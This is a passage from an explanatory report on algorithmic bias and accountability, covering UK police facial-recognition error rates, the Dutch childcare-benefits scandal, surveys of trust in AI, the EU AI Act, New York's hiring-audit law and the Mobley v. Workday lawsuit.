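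The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, reports a test of this software. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets, to search about 180,000 custody photos divided evenly between six groups. For some searches, the photos being searched included another one of the volunteer. For the rest they did not, so any match was false.

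The second column of the table shows how often the software found the right person. The other columns show how often a search for someone who was not in the gallery produced at least one false match.

| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
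| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70 the ratio was about five, but the difference in their rates was 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at the higher threshold. Those at risk are innocent people in the gallery, usually from the same group as the person the police are looking for.

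A threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches but created a different gap between groups. The software then found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, but it does not lead the police to an innocent person.

The laboratory also points out that the choice of whom the police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. The laboratory estimated that this share would fall to 9% if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women would still be greatly over-represented, because they account for only about 1% of the arrests in its figures.

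Wilding and Boffey revealed from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that the police had known of the problem for over a year. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month.

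The forces' complaint has some merit. The laboratory used sharp photos, whereas a blurred security camera image will score lower even against the right person, so a strict threshold probably rejects more correct matches in practice than in the test. But the documents don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. The Home Office and the police have refused to disclose the current threshold, though the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, that rate required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, a range in which false matches were very uneven.

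Uneven false matches probably originate in model development, since NIST blames training data that lacks diversity, but the threshold chosen at deployment determines how many people they affect. The Home Office's own tests had already found in 2022 that the software produced more false positives for women than for men and that results differed between racial groups, so the failure was keeping it in use at a setting where those differences mattered.

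The official safeguard is human review, in which a trained operator and then an investigator must look at each possible match. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a man named Choudhury whom Thames Valley Police arrested after a face search. The force accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology" but denied racial profiling, saying officers had assessed the images themselves. However, CV screeners in the experiment followed biased recommendations, so officers who review a match may also be influenced by the system's bias.

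In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on these searches. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on The Guardian, some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, not evidence. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that officers did not always log their use of the software. It also reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That share suggests the police have not gone back to the stricter setting.

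Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that figure means little without complete logs. Useful monitoring would record the threshold and candidates for every search, and whether later enquiries cleared each person the police pursued. Inspectors could then compare how often the police pursued innocent people in each demographic group. The government has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. It also announced an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

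### Finding the cause of a recorded gap

Deployment records show disparities more reliably than they show the causes. In 2025, for instance, South Wales Police officers used a phone app to scan the faces of 271 people they had chosen. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports, from figures that campaigners obtained, that 24% of those scanned were from ethnic minorities. Ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the area's population, so they were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned. Measured against their 11% share of arrests, the ratio is about two and a half. Neither comparison shows whether officers were prejudiced, patrolled some districts more heavily or responded to calls from the public. The same policing habits may also have affected the arrest figures.

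An organisation can learn more from monitoring a system if it plans a comparison in advance. If Amsterdam had kept sending a random share of applications through the old process during the pilot, it could have compared the model with caseworkers on similar people at the same time. Instead, the model replaced the old process entirely. Kentucky's law began on a known date, so Stevenson could compare decisions before and after it, although other things in the courts may also have changed. A court system would get stronger evidence by first introducing a score in a few randomly chosen counties.

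Random checks are also useful where a system's decisions hide its mistakes. A welfare office that investigates only flagged applications never learns what the model missed, and lenders never learn which of the applicants they refused would have repaid. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged applications, or lending to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off, reveals some of these mistakes. But it also means that some innocent people will be investigated and some loans will fail.

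Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms, because a vendor that tests hundreds of fair positions will find a few large gaps by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. For a position with few applicants, combining several months of data is better than combining different jobs, provided the model and its cut-off have not changed.

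## Case inquiries and surveys on accountability and trust

Deployment records can show that an organisation treated groups differently, but they rarely show who knew about it or why nobody stopped it. Parliamentary committees, regulators and courts can often find out, because they have the power to demand documents and question officials. They mostly act after serious harm, so their cases aren't typical, and they can't establish what would have happened without the algorithm. Surveys reach many more people, but they record opinions about AI, not how AI treated anyone.

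### How a bias survives when nobody answers for it

Suppose a benefits office buys a model that ranks claims for investigation, and the model wrongly gives high scores to people who move house often. One claimant gets a letter that demands two years of receipts and doesn't mention the model. If she finds out about the model and complains, she can argue only about her own claim, because nobody can see the pattern without comparing thousands of scores. Her caseworker says the system picked her file. The office cites the vendor's tests, and the vendor replies that its product only ranks claims and that caseworkers make the decisions.

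All of these statements can be true. The vendor has the code but never learns how the investigations ended, while the office knows the outcomes but can't inspect the code. The bias persists because nobody who could detect it is required to check for it. If these obstacles are greater for one group than for another, weak accountability also creates a new disparity.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

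The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate, and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to choose which applications an official should check. According to the privacy association IAPP, the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who checked a high-scoring application got no explanation of the score.

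The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its findings in July 2020. Its statement, *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, concludes that the office broke data protection law in how it handled applicants' nationality. The authority objected to three practices. The model used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator. Inspectors also used nationality to look for organised fraud, a practice that the law firm Pinsent Masons summarises as "unnecessary and prohibited". Finally, the office still held dual-nationality records for about 1.4 million people in May 2018, although it should have deleted them in January 2014. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner", as the Columbia Basin Herald reported.

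After selecting parents for a check, the office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. In a hypothetical case, a family has childcare costs of €15,000, of which the state pays €12,000 and the parents owe €3,000. If the parents can prove only €2,500 of their share, one-thirtieth of the total costs is unproven, so a proportionate demand would be one-thirtieth of the benefit, or €400. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they would have to repay the full €12,000. The office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), and many families fell deep into debt.

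The right of appeal did little to protect parents, who usually lost in court because the judges shared the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that Wolfsen called the court's rulings against the parents "of an unprecedented seriousness".

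A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that it had found institutional bias and that officials had withheld information from parliament or misled it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The cabinet resigned the next month. The data authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021. It fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (Dutch News, 2022). The fines probably mattered less than the resignations, since the state was in effect paying itself.

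### What the model did and what people did

Accounts of the affair often blame "the algorithm", but most of the damage needed decisions by legislators, officials and judges. The table separates them.

| Part of the affair | Where the fault lay | What could have reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk | Model development | Removing the indicator and checking for proxies |
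| Inspectors searched for fraud by nationality | Administration | Limits on which records staff may keep and search |
| The blacklist held people on slight evidence | Administration | A standard of proof and a way off the list |
| The office reclaimed the full benefit after small errors | The law, as officials read it | Proportionate repayment |
| Courts upheld these demands | Judicial review | Judges who weigh the harm to the family |

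The blacklist covered about a quarter of a million people, and an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. Being on the list also raised a person's score in the benefits system.

The dates help separate the effects of the model from those of the repayment rule. The office stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, a year before the Council of State changed its reading of the law. During that year, a family could still owe a whole year's benefit over a small gap in its receipts. With proportionate repayment, a biased model would still have unfairly subjected non-Dutch parents to more checks, but it would not have ruined them. It remains unclear how many families the model selected and how many the office found through tips or inspectors' own searches.

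A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice". That July, the data authority said that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Trust surveys and their wording

The largest recent survey is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. They asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how willing they were to rely on AI systems and share information with them. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, with 57% willing in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

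In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of 5,410 American adults were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. The share was the same among the roughly 1,000 AI experts surveyed, although they were much more optimistic about AI in general. Concern about bias evidently doesn't come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

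People answer differently when asked to compare AI with humans. In an earlier Pew survey of about 11,000 Americans, published in 2023, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and 66% would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make them. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Among those who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 53% expected AI to reduce it and 13% expected it to make the problem worse. Someone can therefore worry about biased AI, expect it to be less biased than a manager, and still not want it to decide, so a single figure for "trust in AI" combines different views.

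### An experiment with avatar interviewers

*Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an interviewer's appearance affects how fair a rejection seems. The researchers recruited 228 people in Britain, Germany and the United States and analysed the answers of 215 (press reports give 220). Each participant had a spoken interview of about three minutes for an imaginary customer-support job. The interviewer was a lifelike avatar controlled by a language model, and it was Black or white and male or female. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an avatar that matched their race, gender, both or neither.

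Every participant then watched the avatar deliver the same rejection, whatever they had said in the interview. The table shows how fair they thought the outcome was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the avatar shared with the participant | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Neither race nor gender | 2.90 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Both | 2.92 |

People who shared exactly one trait with the avatar rated the outcome least fair. Participants also suspected ethnic bias slightly more when the avatar's race differed from their own (2.19 against 1.82 out of 5). These differences are small, and the team tested about ten outcomes, so one or two could be due to chance. The odd pattern in the table especially should be replicated before anyone designs an interview system around it.

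Lau and colleagues measured applicants' trust only before the rejection, when it was high whether or not the avatar matched, and they had no group of successful applicants for comparison. Their experiment therefore could not support Nordqvist's statement, in *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (2026), that applicants' trust deteriorated when they didn't get the job. Better evidence on the effect of an unfavourable decision comes from Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu's *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), in which participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was strongly biased against some groups.

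### Does trust follow fairness?

In the avatar experiment, participants were treated identically, but their perceptions differed. One participant called the decision fair "given my lack of experience", although the researchers had set it in advance. When people are given no reasons for a decision, they supply their own, which can lead them to accept an arbitrary process or reject a sound one.

Bias lowers trust only if people learn about it. The Black patients whom the American care algorithm ranked too low had no way of knowing that equally ill white patients scored higher, so surveying them would have revealed nothing about the algorithm. People who do know about a bias may stay away. Lau and colleagues cite experimental evidence that qualified women are less likely to apply when they know a hiring algorithm is gender-biased.

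Trust is therefore a poor measure of fairness. A company could raise it with a friendlier avatar without changing the model. Low trust is also sometimes justified, rather than a misunderstanding that better communication should correct. A Dutch parent with a foreign passport was right to distrust the tax office in 2016, and so were the welfare recipients who criticised Amsterdam's fraud model before its pilot. It makes more sense to help people tell fair systems from unfair ones, by giving them test results, reasons for decisions and a working appeals process, and to accept that some of them will then trust AI less.

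### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Examples given by Euronews (2025) include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the Act's current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 10, on data governance, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) to use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign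 this oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The Act gives the provider and the deployer separate duties, which makes it harder for either to blame the other.

None of these duties applies to hiring or credit models yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance costlier than expected. This is a fair reason, since a company can't easily show that its data is "sufficiently representative" before anyone has agreed on how to test it. But the delay also has a lasting effect, because a vendor that lawfully puts a system on the market before the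 new date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A biased system could therefore stay exempt because its vendor doesn't improve it.

Other laws apply in the meantime. The Dutch authority based its fines on data protection law, and European equality law forbids indirect discrimination whether or not a computer is involved.

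Organisations often can't measure bias because they don't hold data on ethnicity or health, and privacy law restricts collecting it. A new Article 4a in the 2026 regulation should help. It lets providers and deployers of both high-risk and other systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. For most systems, though, the article only permits this processing and "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

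The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. This is a loss, given how readily the volunteers who screened CVs followed biased advice, although general training might not have helped them much.

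### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City has had a narrower law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure.

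*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures are hard to interpret because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its recruiters have enough discretion to put the tool outside the law.

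In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, according to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law, because applicants who never get a notice don't know they have a reason to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

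A later state audit found that the city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

### The federal retreat and the Workday case

American federal agencies have moved away from pursuing disparate-impact claims, which are based on unequal effects. An executive order made enforcement a low priority in April 2025, and the legal opinion on hiring and the new lending rule followed in 2026. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and the most important suit is *Mobley v. Workday*.

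Workday sells recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant over 40 with a disability, says that employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Some of the applicants who joined him describe quick rejections at hours when nobody was likely to be working, according to HR Dive. They argue that this suggests the software rejected them.

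Workday first argued that a vendor is not an employer. According to Law360, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible in July 2024 that employment discrimination law could apply to the company as an agent of employers who delegate part of their screening to it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley on this point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

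The court has since made several further rulings:

- In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim together.
- In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, and not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive (2026)).
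- In June, she allowed claims under California law. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).
- In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal against the March ruling, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

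No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does, saying its tools look only at qualifications. On November 10, 2026, it asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider class action that the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants report the same rejections and silence from employers that had not switched on the AI features. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

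Workday's argument is partly reasonable, because each employer configures the features, and the pymetrics records showed that one vendor's models can have adverse impact in some positions but not in most others. But if applicants have to prove their case employer by employer, they need to know which employers used the AI features, and employers rarely tell them. In 2025 the court treated the use of a common recommendation system as a single policy. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court described the shared injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates".

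According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over doesn't record it. After more than three years of litigation, nobody has publicly calculated the selection rate for older applicants, which is the first number an auditor would want.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The Workday case is a good argument for making audits compulsory, because an organisation that never measures a disparity is in a stronger legal position than one that does. Publicity can also push companies to reduce bias. The face-analysis companies that *Gender Shades* named cut their error rates within months, though they had not published such figures themselves. The pymetrics researchers had the company's permission for their work, but an auditor without permission would need a legal right to the data to do the same.

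Critics reply that a compulsory audit can become a formality. The employer or vendor usually pays the auditor, and the figures can hide disparities, for example when an auditor pools jobs with different gaps. Small employers may have too few applicants for a meaningful ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to the four-fifths rule also applies here, because an employer that must publish its impact ratios may start choosing people by race to improve them. That risk is real, but an employer can also respond by looking for a better measure of job performance, much as the new label for the care algorithm reduced a racial gap without using race.

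A more practical weakness of New York's law is its low fines, which are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although they can add up daily. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 might rather risk these fines than publish a figure that rejected applicants could use in court. Lawmakers could raise the fines, or have employers send results to a regulator who publishes them only if the employer fails to act. The second option would produce more honest audits, but it would keep useful evidence from the people the tool had harmed.

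On balance, the case for compulsory audits is good, but New York's experience provides little evidence of how well they work because so few employers seem to have carried them out. A better law would define the covered tools by what they do, so that employers couldn't exempt themselves. It would also require audits to include age and report results for each type of job, and let the regulator repeat the calculations.

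### Whether appeals and impact assessments work

Appeals can correct many mistakes for the people who use them. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare insurers in the United States refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those appealed, at least in part. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. But if wrongly refused patients appealed and won at these rates, only about 96 in every 1,000 would get the decision changed. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm played a part.

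An appeal corrects one decision but does not change the model. To find a bias, the organisation has to count reversals by group and report them to whoever maintains the model. A group that rarely appeals will have few reversals even if the model is heavily biased against it, so the organisation should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

In an impact assessment, an organisation records before launch whom a system could harm, how it will check for harm and who will deal with complaints. Canada has required one for automated decisions in federal departments since 2020, and the AI Act will require one from public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders, once its postponed duties take effect. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether assessments reduce bias, because researchers have not compared similar agencies with and without them.

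For its welfare-fraud pilot, Amsterdam did most of what a good assessment involves but did not predict that the bias would change direction. It abandoned the model because it had decided beforehand what the pilot should achieve, measured the results on real applicants and was willing to act on them. The Dutch tax office, by contrast, faced complaints, lawsuits and press reports for years, but nobody with the power to stop the recoveries had to respond to them.
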